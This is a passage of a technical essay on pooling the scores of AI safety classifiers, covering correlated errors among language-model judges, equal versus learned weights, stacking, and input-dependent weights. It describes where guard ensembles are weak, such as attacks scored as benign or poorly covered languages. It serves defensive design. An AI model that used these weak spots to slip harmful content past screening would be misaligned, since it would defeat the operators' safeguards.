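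Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found similar instability in a panel of nine language-model judges. Weights computed from the inverse of the judges' error-correlation matrix, which the formula above also uses, beat a majority vote by up to 1.4 percentage points on three test sets but were 2.5 points worse on the fourth.

### When equal averaging does harm

The optimal combination is never worse than the strong classifier alone, but an equal average can be. Setting w₁ = w₂ gives

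$$D_{\text{equal}} = \frac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}}$$

With separations of 3 and 1 and r = 0, this is 2.83, and detection at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 75% to 69%. The equal average beats the strong classifier only if

$$\frac{d_2}{d_1} > \sqrt{2(1+r)} - 1$$

The break-even ratio is 0.41 at r = 0, 0.63 at r = 1/3 and 0.79 at r = 0.6. The weaker score should get a positive weight whenever d₂/d₁ exceeds r. In the wide range between r and the break-even ratio, the weaker score contains useful evidence, but an equal average makes the system worse.

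This result applies to scores with the same spread, such as those an operator has standardised. Calibrated log-odds behave differently. In this model, classifier i's log-odds are its score, measured from the midpoint between the class means, multiplied by dᵢ. A logarithmic pool with equal weights therefore already gives the strong score three times the weight of the weak one, which is optimal at r = 0. With t = d₂/d₁, it beats the strong classifier alone if

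$$r < \frac{t + t^3}{2}$$

For separations of 3 and 1, that limit is 0.19.

| Correlation r | Best weight on the weak score, relative to the strong one | Separation with the best weights | Equal average of standardised scores | Equal average of calibrated log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 3.16 | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 3.03 | 2.58 | 2.99 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.45 | 2.89 |
| 0.6 | −0.33 | 3.16 | 2.24 | 2.71 |

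Much of the weighting therefore comes from calibration, so a weak classifier that is overconfident gets too much weight. If its log-odds are three times too large, they have the same spread as the strong classifier's, and the pool's separation at r = 0 falls back to 2.83.

### The same limit in pairs of people

*Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) reports a break-even ratio close to 0.41 in a vision experiment. Two people each watched two brief displays of six striped patches and separately decided which display contained the one patch with slightly higher contrast than the others. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision. The team measured the sensitivity of each person and each pair by how steeply their choices changed with the difference in contrast.

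They compared four accounts of what the pair shares. If the partners settle disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair's sensitivity is the mean of theirs, (s₁ + s₂)/2. If they learn to follow the better observer, the pair's sensitivity is the larger of s₁ and s₂. If they share only how confident they are, it is at most (s₁ + s₂)/√2. If they share both what they saw and how reliable it is, it is at most √(s₁² + s₂²). The last two formulas are the equal average and the optimum of the Gaussian model at r = 0.

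In the first experiment, the members of each of the 15 pairs had similar sensitivities, and the pairs did significantly better than their better members. The second experiment used 11 pairs, and the experimenters secretly added visual noise for one partner, both or neither on randomly chosen trials. The pairs again beat their better members when both partners had the same noise or none. When only one partner had noise, there was no reliable gain, and most pairs with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 did worse than their better member.

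Across all conditions, a straight line fitted to the benefit had a slope of 0.60 and an intercept of 0.74, where confidence sharing predicts 0.71 for both. The fitted line crosses from loss to gain at a ratio of 0.43. In two further experiments, the gain disappeared in 14 pairs who could exchange only their choices, but remained in 11 pairs who could talk but never learned the right answer.

The confidence-sharing model attributes the loss to partners expressing confidence on different scales. Each partner in effect reports how large the perceived difference is relative to his or her own noise, and the pair adds the two reports as though they were equally good evidence. Bahrami and colleagues concede that pairs might instead have shared both contrast and reliability and used them poorly, though they never observed a pair explicitly sharing both. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence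 accumulation to social exchange of confidence* (2023) cites many studies in which the same expression of confidence meant very different levels of uncertainty in different people.

Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021), in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, repeated the test with partners who couldn't speak but felt each other's force through linked handles. Pairs above a ratio of 0.4 beat their better member, and pairs below it did worse. The fitted line had a slope of 0.64 and an intercept of 0.66, so the crossing point is 0.53. Only four or five pairs were that unequal (the paper's counts differ slightly), so the replication is stronger evidence for the pattern than for the exact limit.

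Other studies tested whether the gain requires discussion. Bownds (2012) quotes the abstract of a study by Koriat, who reproduced the gain without contact between partners by always taking the more confident person's answer. On questions that most participants got wrong, this rule did worse than the better individual, because confidence followed the majority view instead of accuracy. *Does interaction matter?* (2014) reports that the same rule matched discussion when partners were similarly reliable but was less accurate when they weren't. It attributes this to people who talk also judging how credible the other's confidence is.

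An operator of safety classifiers can measure each classifier's separation with labelled tests, so the 0.41 limit applies only if the operator ignores that information. The limit is also a best case, because it assumes that the partners' errors are unrelated.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models that judge the same items share many errors. Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers. On three test sets they decided how two statements relate or which of two explanations fits better, with 1,000 items per set and 100 human labels for each item. On a fourth they chose the better of two chatbot responses. On the first set, MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

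$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Here k is the number of judges and φ̄ is their average error correlation. The same formula gives the total weight of n equally informative classifiers in Neyman's normal model, although φ̄ measures the correlation between right-or-wrong verdicts, not scores. On the four sets, the effective number ranged from 2.0 to 2.5. With the average error correlation found on MNLI, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

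| Test | Panel | Majority vote | Best member | Vote predicted if errors were independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9 models | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | Kohli |
| SNLI | 9 models | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | Kohli |
| AlphaNLI | 9 models | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | Kohli |
| RewardBench | 9 models | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | Kohli |
| Colombian law | 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% | not reported | Manrique and colleagues |

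Agreement among the judges was much weaker evidence than it looked. When all nine gave the same answer on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using models from different developers didn't solve the problem, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

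These figures somewhat overstate the case against panels. Kohli picked the best judge using the same labels used to measure its accuracy, and the best judge varied by test. Some answers counted as errors on the language tests are also defensible readings of sentences on which people disagree. But errors still had a correlation of 0.44 on the chatbot test, which has definite right answers.

The last row of the table comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Individual accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, so this panel was much more unequal than Kohli's. The majority vote got about 19 fewer questions right than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model. Weak members alone can't explain this, because a majority would have been right about 98% of the time if the 15 models had erred independently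 at their measured rates. On questions that several models got wrong, an average of 87% of those models chose the same wrong option.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer but that voting can't recover it. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because fifteen models guessing independently at random would produce at least one correct answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

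### Better than the average member, worse than the best

The average accuracy of the 15 models was 74.5%, so the vote beat the typical member by about 10 percentage points while losing to the best by 6. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, explain why disagreement helps in the first comparison but guarantees nothing in the second. For losses such as squared error and logarithmic loss, they prove that

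$$\text{expected loss} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}$$

Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible model. Bias is the loss from the gap between a model's typical prediction and the best possible one, variance is how much its predictions change with the training data, and diversity is how much the members' predictions differ from the combined one. The result holds only if the pooling rule matches the loss: the linear pool for squared error and the logarithmic pool for logarithmic loss.

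Diversity always reduces the pool's loss relative to its members' average loss, but the pool can still do worse than its best member. In the first version of the running example, if the exchange is harmful, the logarithmic pool's loss is 0.38 and A's alone is 0.01. B and C add diversity, but they raise the average loss by more than that diversity offsets.

Wood and colleagues therefore reject maximising diversity as a goal. In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, an ensemble of small neural networks was more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones but less accurate, because its members were individually worse. Majority voting isn't even guaranteed to do as well as its members do on average. If two of three classifiers miss a harmful exchange, a classifier picked at random has a two-thirds chance of being wrong about it, while the majority vote is certain to be wrong.

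### How far this carries over to safety classifiers

Most of the evidence on language models comes from general-purpose models that answer the same prompt and cast one vote each. A safety ensemble can instead pool graded scores, which preserve the difference between 0.99 and 0.9999, and can include a probe or an exact-match rule, which works differently from a language model. Cunningham and colleagues saw a much larger gain from adding a probe to a language model than from adding a second language model.

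A harmful-or-benign decision has only one wrong answer, so the 87% agreement on wrong options does not apply to safety classifiers. How much a weaker classifier adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks and flags the same benign requests as the strong one. The correlation between misses can differ from the correlation between false alarms, but the Gaussian model uses a single r for both. The model also assumes that extreme scores rarely coincide unless r is very high. If a jailbreak template triggers several classifiers, their most confident false alarms will coincide more often than the model predicts, and the weaker classifiers will add less at the low false-positive rates that operators need.

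The closest test of this kind is a check on toxic comments in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), in which 32 language models classified 1,000 online comments that each had at least 50 human ratings. By the measure Kohli used, the panel was worth only 1.68 independent votes, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.58. If two safety classifiers' scores had that correlation within each class, the weaker one would need more than 58% of the stronger one's separation to get a positive weight, and more than 78% for an equal average of standardised scores to help.

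The effective number of votes depends on what one measures. Li and colleagues measured right-or-wrong errors on the three language tests and found that the 32 judges were worth about two effective votes. When they measured how much the judges differed in their departures from the spread of human answers, the same judges were worth between 4.2 and 6.5 human raters. That variety doesn't by itself make the panel more accurate, but it can help an operator choose members.

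Li and colleagues examined every possible panel of five and of seven judges on all four datasets. Panels of the most accurate individual judges were never the best. Replacing at most two members of such a panel raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and its effective size by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The improvement is probably somewhat inflated, because the team chose and scored the panels on the same items. Still, it matches the Gaussian model, in which a weak independent classifier can add more than a strong redundant one. An experiment with seven safeguards tests the question on misuse itself, and also bears on when one classifier should decide alone.

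## Should fixed weights be equal or learned?

In the normal model, the best weights depend on each classifier's separation and on the correlations between classifiers, all of which an operator has to estimate from labelled data. Equal weights require no estimates. Economists who combine forecasts have compared the two approaches for decades, and equal weights have done better surprisingly often.

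### The forecast combination puzzle

Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination forecasts of output growth in a seven-country data set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 to make a separate growth forecast from each of up to 73 economic indicators per country. These forecasts were unstable and on average did worse than a simple projection from past growth, but combinations of them often did better. The most successful combinations, such as the plain mean, responded least to how well each forecast had done recently, a pattern Stock and Watson called the forecast combination puzzle. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in *Forecast combinations*, review more than fifty years of research on combining forecasts and describe the simple average as hard to beat.

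Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the result to errors in the estimated weights. A calculation with two unbiased forecasts shows how this works. Let e₁ and e₂ be their errors, w the weight on the first forecast, w* the best weight, and V(w) the variance of the combined error. Then

$$V(w) = V(w^*) + (w-w^*)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e_1-e_2)$$

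Suppose the errors are independent, with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a combined variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so even perfect weights would reduce the variance by only 4%.

Estimated weights miss w* by a random amount. If someone fits the weights for k forecasters by regression on n past errors, the expected extra variance is about (k − 1)V(w*)/n. Learned weights therefore beat equal ones only if

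$$n > (k-1)\,\frac{V(w^*)}{V_{\text{equal}}-V(w^*)}$$

In the example, that takes more than 24 past forecasts, or six years of quarterly data. With ten forecasters and the same relative gain available, it takes more than 216 quarters, or 54 years, which is longer than the period Stock and Watson studied.

The puzzle arises mostly when the forecasters are of similar quality. If their error variances are 1 and 9, the best weights give a combined variance of 0.9 and equal weights give 2.5, so a handful of past forecasts is enough to justify learning the weights.

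Correlated errors make the weights harder to estimate. Suppose two forecasters are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. With 25 past forecasts, the regression weight has a standard error of about 0.30 around its correct value of 0.5, while an estimate that ignores the correlation and uses only the two error variances has a standard error of about 0.06. Smith and Wallis therefore support the common advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights. That advice has a drawback when one forecaster is much better, because the correlation then determines whether the weaker one should get any weight.

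*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that estimated weights can also bias the combination even when every individual forecast is unbiased. The supposedly optimal combination is then not guaranteed to beat equal weights, or even the original forecasts. Weights that fit one decade may also not suit the next. Stock and Watson found their results hard to explain if the relationships between indicators and growth had stayed the same.

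### Tests with probability forecasts

A safety classifier estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event rather than a quantity such as economic growth. In *Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2005) studied forecasts of such events, using an online contest that asked 1,966 people for the probability that each team would win its game. They combined the forecasts for 210 American football games from the 2003 season with linear and logarithmic pools, weighting people equally or by their accumulated scores. They also tried pools of only the best past performers.

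| Combination | Mean squared error | Mean logarithmic loss | Favourites that won, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 0.217 | 0.626 | 144 |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 0.225 | 0.655 | 144 |
| Logarithmic, performance weights | 0.224 | 0.650 | 143 |
| Logarithmic, best 200 forecasters | 0.219 | 0.632 | 141 |
| Betting market with play money | 0.211 | 0.614 | 142 |

Performance weights made almost no difference, nor did restricting the linear pool to the best forecasters, and none of the differences between these averages was statistically significant. But this was a weak test of performance weights, because the formula gave the best forecasters too little extra weight. It added the same number of points to everyone's score so that the lowest became zero, then set weights in proportion to the results. If the worst forecaster had lost 8,000 points, a typical one had broken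 even and the best had gained 2,000, the best would have received only 1.25 times the typical weight. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the formula they chose may explain the result.

The linear and logarithmic pools picked the same number of winners, but the logarithmic pool gave probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Its median squared error was lower than the linear pool's (0.117 against 0.158), but its average was higher because its errors were larger when it was wrong. Low-ranked contestants gave probabilities of 0 or 1 more often than high-ranked ones, and those forecasts strongly influenced the logarithmic pool even after the team had moved them to 0.01 and 0.99. An overconfident guard model would have the same effect in an ensemble.

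*The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) found a better way to use past performance: rank people by a sign of ability, such as the accuracy of a few recent judgments, and average only the top five. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, this was accurate across a wide range of conditions, while both the full average and the single best person did badly in some. The ranking only determines who is included, so small errors in it do little harm.

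*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2015) measured each person's contribution as the drop in the crowd's score when that person was left out. It dropped everyone whose contribution was not positive and weighted the rest by their contributions. With 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, this beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy. Contribution accounts for redundancy, because an accurate person who repeats everyone else adds little. For safety classifiers, the equivalent is to remove one classifier at a time and measure how many more attacks get through at the same false-positive rate.

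Another option is to keep the weights equal and learn a single number, as Satopää and colleagues do in their formula. They describe the method as robust against overfitting. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, its squared error was lower than that of the mean, the median, an ordinary logarithmic pool and a beta-transformed linear pool, even though the data didn't match the distribution the method assumes. These gains, like those Baron and colleagues found from extremising, come from correcting the whole group's confidence, so they aren't evidence for weighting its members differently.

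### The dispute over averaging log-odds

Forecasters also disagree about which average to use when nobody has fitted any weights. In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default. For a yes-or-no question, this is a logarithmic pool with equal weights. He cites two large comparisons in which it beat the mean of probabilities and the median. He also lists several exceptions. For example, he recommends averaging probabilities when models rest on mutually exclusive assumptions, and removing badly calibrated outliers or using the median when there are any.

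*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the opposite default. One objection is that a single unreliable source can move an average of log-odds by any amount, but an average of many probabilities only slightly. Another is based on an example with three mutually exclusive outcomes and three experts, each of whom gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds separately for each outcome gives each one 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of the first outcome depends on whether anyone asked about the other two. The second objection doesn't apply when the only categories are harmful and benign.

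In a counterexample from the replies, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average probability is about 1%, which would make a ticket look well worth buying. Averaging log-odds gives about 1 in 20 million. Another reply applies the same ten numbers to whether a person will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. The right answer is different here because nine people are guessing from the length of the sequence, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

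No rule that uses only the ten numbers can be right in both cases, because the cases differ in what is known about the tenth person. An operator can learn the equivalent about a safety classifier from labelled tests. If nine classifiers return low scores and one returns a high score, the operator needs to know which classifier gave the high score.

A third reply reports a simulation that resembles an ensemble with one well-informed member. Calibrated experts observe the same changing probability at different random times, so the last to look knows everything the others know. The best forecast would copy that expert's, but nobody knows who looked last. More extreme forecasts tend to come from later observers, and averaging log-odds gives those forecasts more influence. Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and its advantage grew as the underlying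 probability became more volatile.

The tests on real forecasts are harder to interpret because averaging log-odds usually gives a more extreme result than averaging probabilities, which is an advantage whenever the forecasters are underconfident. An operator could get some of the same benefit by averaging the probabilities and then making the result more extreme. Corrections of this kind can also become outdated. Sevilla suggested one for a bias among users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, but withdrew it when it no longer helped in a later test.

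Sevilla also concludes that weighting matters much more than the choice of average. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, giving recent forecasts more weight lowered the logarithmic loss of the averaged log-odds from 0.41 to 0.37. Without those weights, switching from averaged probabilities to averaged log-odds lowered the loss from 0.44 to 0.41. The weights followed a fixed formula based on each forecast's age, so nobody had to estimate a separate weight for each forecaster. Large gains from weighting are therefore compatible with the combination puzzle.

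### How safety classifiers differ from forecasters

Three differences between classifiers and human experts favour learned weights. Kahn notes that complex combination models need large training sets, which are rarely available for human experts, but an operator can run every classifier on as many labelled inputs as the budget allows. Classifiers also differ more from one another than the members of most forecasting panels do. Waibl and colleagues measured detection rates from 18% to 95% on plain harmful requests. Finally, a classifier gives the same kind of scores until someone retrains it.

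The normal model gives a rough idea of how many attacks are needed. Suppose that benign inputs are plentiful, that the operator can estimate the spread and correlations of the scores from them, and that m labelled attacks are a random sample of real ones. Learning weights for k classifiers then reduces the squared separation by about (k − 1)/m, compared with the best possible weights:

| Separations and correlation | Squared separation, best weights | Squared separation, equal average of standardised scores | Expected with weights learned from 10 attacks |
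|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1, r = 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| 3 and 1, r = 1/3 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 8.9 |
| 3 and 2.8, r = 0.5 | 11.25 | 11.21 | 11.15 |

Ten attacks are plenty for learning the weights when the classifiers are very unequal. If they are nearly equal, learning takes about 25 attacks to do as well as equal weights, and even with more attacks the gain is negligible. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that equal weights were close to optimal for their probe and fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. Sampling error alone is therefore seldom a good reason to insist on equal weights in a small ensemble.

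A better reason is that the labelled attacks are rarely a random sample of real ones. Most come from benchmarks or hired testers, and real attackers change their methods once a system starts blocking them. Suppose the operator learns weights of 3 to 1 from attacks with separations of 3 and 1, with r = 0. At a 1% false-positive rate, the learned weights detect 80% of these attacks and equal weights detect 69%. On a new style of attack with separations of 1 and 2, the learned weights detect 23% and equal weights detect 42%. If the new style makes up more than about 36% of attacks, equal weights detect more overall. Thousands more labelled attacks in the old style would not change this.

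The large supply of benign labels gives good estimates of false-positive rates and of how often the classifiers raise false alarms together, but it doesn't show which attacks each one misses.

If the operator uses equal weights, calibrated log-odds are a much better starting point than raw scores. Calibration already accounts for much of the difference in how informative the classifiers are, and it requires fitting only one or two numbers per classifier.

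### Logistic stacking and shrinkage

Stacking means training a second model on the outputs of the first ones. In logistic stacking, the second model is a logistic regression on the classifiers' log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i$$

Here ℓᵢ is the log-odds of classifier i's score. The operator chooses b and the weights to minimise the total logarithmic loss on labelled inputs that none of the classifiers were trained on. If a classifier was trained on those inputs, its scores will be more accurate on them than on new inputs, and it will get too much weight.

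The formula is a generalised logarithmic pool with a free constant, so the weights can have any sum. A single fit corrects each classifier's overconfidence, allows for overlap and extremises the result as far as the data justify. In the first version of the running example, suppose the fit gives A a weight of 1 and B and C weights of 0.5 each because their evidence overlaps. The pooled probability is then 0.97, against 0.91 for the Bayes sum.

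The constant b depends on the share of harmful inputs in the training data, so it needs the same base-rate correction as a single classifier's score. If half of the training inputs are harmful, but only one exchange in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, the operator has to add ln(1/999), or −6.9, to b and leave the weights the same.

Logistic stacking can fail when one classifier is very strong. If some threshold on A's score separates every harmful training input from every benign one, larger weights always improve the fit and the best weights are infinite. Shrinkage prevents this by adding a penalty for weights that move away from a simple default:

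$$\text{total loss} + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-c)^2$$

The penalty strength λ determines how far the weights can differ from a common value c, which the operator can fit at the same time. If λ is zero, this is ordinary stacking. If λ is very large, every classifier gets the weight c, and the result is essentially the one-parameter formula of Satopää and colleagues. If A separates the training data perfectly, c also needs a limit, because otherwise all the weights could grow together.

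The two-forecaster example shows why a compromise helps. Let g be the distance from the equal weight to the best one and v the variance of the estimated weight. Moving the estimate a fraction s of the way back to the equal weight gives a mean squared error of (1 − s)²v + s²g², which is smallest when

$$s = \frac{v}{v+g^2}$$

With 24 past forecasts, v and g² are both about 0.01, so s is one half. Learned weights and equal weights each add 0.025 to the variance, and weights halfway between them add 0.0125.

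The operator doesn't know g, so they have to choose λ by testing on held-out data. Holding out random inputs is a poor choice because every style of attack would appear in both the training and the test data. Holding out one whole style at a time shows how well the weights work on a style they weren't trained on, and will usually favour stronger shrinkage.

### Learned weights for screening DNA orders

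A system for screening DNA orders uses both non-negative weights and this kind of test. Companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequences with lists of known hazards, but this comparison can miss a dangerous protein unlike any on the list. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) combines the comparison with two other signals. A panel of five language models from different developers scores the protein's hazard from a description, and an embedding (a list of numbers representing a text's meaning) measures how similar that description is to those of known toxins.

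The panel's score is a plain average of the three middle scores, while a logistic regression learns the weights of the three signals. Equal weights for similar members and learned weights for very different ones is a sensible division, since the potential gains from learning lie mostly among the different ones. If a signal gets a negative weight, Hasan removes the most negative one and fits the rest again until no weight is negative. A higher hazard score can therefore never make an order look safer. A rule called conformal risk control then sets the threshold, choosing the highest one at which

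$$\frac{\text{missed hazards in the calibration set}+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where n is the number of hazards in the calibration set and α is the target miss rate. With α at 5% and about 55 hazards, the rule allows one miss. A target of 0.1% would need at least 999 hazards even if the system missed none of them. The guarantee assumes that future hazards resemble the calibration set.

The test used 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins and held out one of ten biological families of toxin at a time. Hasan refitted the weights and the threshold for different combinations of signals:

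| Signals | Average miss rate | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence comparison alone | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding alone | 0.45% | 6.85% |
| Language-model panel alone | 0% | 1.75% |
| Panel and embedding | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 0.5% |

Sequence comparison alone was useless on unfamiliar families, because it could meet the target miss rate only by flagging everything. Adding it to the other two signals made the result slightly worse. A likely reason is that toxins in the training data had relatives on the reference list, while the held-out family had none, so the regression learned a weight for sequence comparison that was too high for that family.

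These differences are small, however. The ten test sets contain 276 harmless proteins, and the 0.5% is a single false alarm, compared with about five for the panel alone. The tests cover 138 toxins, so even with no misses, the true miss rate could be about 2%. The answers may also have leaked in two ways. The panel's instructions named some toxins as examples, and the descriptions include keywords from a database whose "Toxin" keyword defines which proteins count as hazards. If that keyword was still in the descriptions, the inputs to both the panel and the embedding contained the answer.

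Hasan doesn't report a result for equal weights, so the study can't show whether learning the weights helped. It does show that a signal can stop being useful on an unfamiliar kind of hazard while its learned weight stays the same.

### Learning the weights during use

An operator could instead adjust the weights as the system runs. Neyman and Roughgarden analyse this for logarithmic pools in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*. In each round, an algorithm sets the weights before it sees the forecasts, then learns the outcome and incurs the pool's logarithmic loss. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round approaches zero.

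Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee this. Suppose there are two forecasters and T rounds, and the first forecaster has a weight of at least one half. An adversary makes that forecaster give the true outcome a probability of e⁻ᵀ, while the other gives it one half. The pool's probability is at most about e^(−T/2), so its loss in this one round is at least about T/2. The second forecaster is perfect from then on, so the best fixed weights lose almost nothing in total. Over 100 rounds the algorithm's regret is about 50, and a longer run doesn't help because the adversary can choose a smaller probability to match.

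The linear pool doesn't have this problem, because its probability can't fall below any one forecaster's probability multiplied by that forecaster's weight. Good algorithms for learning the weights have existed since the 1990s.

The logarithmic pool regains a guarantee if the forecasters are assumed to be calibrated. An outcome that a calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 0.000001 happens about once in a million times, so disastrous rounds are very rare. The adversary can still choose how the forecasters' errors are related. Under this assumption, *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* describes an algorithm whose expected regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T log T. After each outcome, the algorithm moves the weights a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and a regularising term keeps any weight from reaching zero. The guarantee also holds for roughly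 calibrated forecasters if none understates a probability by more than a constant factor.

The bound is useful only over a very long run. With three classifiers and a million exchanges, the constants in the proof allow an average regret of about 29 per exchange, whereas returning 0.5 every time would give an average loss of only 0.69. The algorithm would probably do far better than its worst case, but we can't tell from the theorem how much better.

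Misuse screening also violates the theorem's calibration assumption, because attackers look for harmful prompts that a classifier scores as almost certainly benign. Limiting every score to between 0.01 and 0.99 removes the need for that assumption. The pool then stays within the same limits, its loss never exceeds 4.6, and standard algorithms guarantee regret of order √T. However, A can no longer return scores like 0.9999, which made it near-decisive.

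The harder problem is that an operator seldom learns the outcome. Usually nobody labels a harmful exchange that the system allowed, and labels for blocked exchanges alone would leave out the misses that ought to change the weights. The operator can have people review a random sample of all traffic, but if one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, reviewing 10,000 exchanges yields only about ten harmful ones. That may be enough to notice that a weight is badly wrong, but it is too few to adjust the weights often.

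## When do input-dependent weights beat fixed ones?

Fixed weights, whether equal or learned, give a classifier the same influence on every kind of exchange, even if it works much better on some kinds than on others. The system recomputes input-dependent weights for each input, using the classifiers' scores or other features of the exchange, such as its language, length or topic. These other features can add information because a score already reflects its classifier's confidence but may not reflect that the classifier is unreliable in a particular language, such as Welsh.

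### Counting confidence twice

It seems natural to give the most weight to whichever classifier is most confident. In a logarithmic pool, this counts confidence twice, because a confident classifier's log-odds are already large. Suppose the operator weights each classifier's log-odds by their own size:

$$\ell_{\text{conf}} = \frac{\sum_i |\ell_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\ell_i|}$$

In the first version of the running example, A's weight rises from one third to 0.67. The pooled log-odds rise from 0.79 to 2.71 and the pooled probability from 0.69 to 0.94, which is above the 0.91 that Bayes' rule gives for independent classifiers. The 0.94 would be defensible if B's and C's evidence overlapped, but this weighting rule doesn't use any information about overlap.

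A little algebra shows where the excess comes from. If A's log-odds are a, B's are −b and C's are −c, the rule gives

$$\frac{a^2-b^2-c^2}{a+b+c} = (a-b-c) + \frac{2bc}{a+b+c}$$

The first term on the right is the Bayes sum, and the second is the excess, here 0.34. The excess is zero if either B or C returns 0.5, so the rule is exact when only one of them disagrees with A. When both disagree, the rule doesn't add their evidence together.

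When the classifiers agree, the same rule understates their combined evidence. It combines three scores of 0.8 into 0.8, although the Bayes sum gives 0.985. The rule therefore ranks the running example above an exchange with three scores of 0.8, which is the wrong order if the classifiers are independent. Changing the threshold can't fix the order, but an equally weighted logarithmic pool ranks both exchanges correctly.

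Score-based weights harm a linear pool less because it makes too little use of confidence to begin with. Weighting A, B and C by the distance of their scores from 0.5 raises the linear pool's result from 0.50 to 0.61, which is still below that of the plain logarithmic pool.

Neyman and Roughgarden give a more general warning in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*. They require their algorithm to choose its weights before it sees the forecasts, because weights that depend on the forecasts can reproduce almost any function of them. For forecasts of 90% and 50%, a logarithmic pool with weights of 0.39 and 0.61 gives 70%, the same answer as an equally weighted linear pool. In the running example, varying the weights can produce any probability from 0.20 to 0.99. A formula for score-dependent weights is therefore a new pooling rule, and calling its coefficients weights doesn't justify it.

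Score-dependent weights can help correct miscalibration. If a classifier is reliable up to 0.9 but overconfident above that, giving it less weight at those higher scores replaces its log-odds ℓ with w(ℓ)ℓ, which is a calibration curve. The operator can instead fit that curve for each classifier separately and keep the pooling weights fixed.

### What the scores leave out

Let z stand for features of the exchange other than the scores, and s for the scores. Bayes' rule then gives

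$$\ln\frac{P(H \mid s,z)}{P(\text{not }H \mid s,z)} = \ln\frac{\pi(z)}{1-\pi(z)} + \ln\frac{P(s \mid H,z)}{P(s \mid \text{not }H,z)}$$

where π(z) is the base rate among exchanges with those features. If the last term is the same for every z, the weights shouldn't depend on z either. Input-dependent weights can help only if the same scores are stronger evidence on some inputs than on others.

Real classifiers often meet this condition. PIGuard's flag is strong evidence of prompt injection but almost no evidence of a jailbreak. Llama Guard 2's calibration depends on which language model wrote the response, and that model can't be identified from the score.

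The gain can be large. Suppose classifier A has a separation of 3 in English and 0.5 in Welsh, classifier B has a separation of 1 in English and 2 in Welsh, and their scores are uncorrelated within each class. The best weights for A and B are then 3 to 1 in English and 1 to 4 in Welsh. At a 1% false-positive rate, the combined score detects 11% of harmful Welsh exchanges with the English weights and 40% with the Welsh weights.

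Calibrating each classifier separately in each language would have the same effect. A's calibrated log-odds would shrink in Welsh, and equal weights would then be right in both languages. Input-dependent weights can therefore help only where calibration hasn't corrected for a difference between inputs, or where the overlap between the classifiers changes.

Bennett, Dumais and Horvitz (2005), in *The Combination of Text Classifiers Using Reliability Indicators*, developed a systematic way to look for such features. A reliability indicator is a variable that helps to predict where a classifier does well or badly, even if it isn't evidence about the right answer. They took the idea from earlier work on tracking a computer user's head, in which the reliability of each visual method depended on lighting and colour. For text, they used four types of indicator:

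| What the indicator measures | Example |
|---|---|
| How much information the document contains | Its length |
| How much of the document the classifier ignores | The share of its features removed before classification |
| How easily a small change in the text would alter the verdict | The variance of the word weights |
| How the classifiers voted | The percentage that agree |

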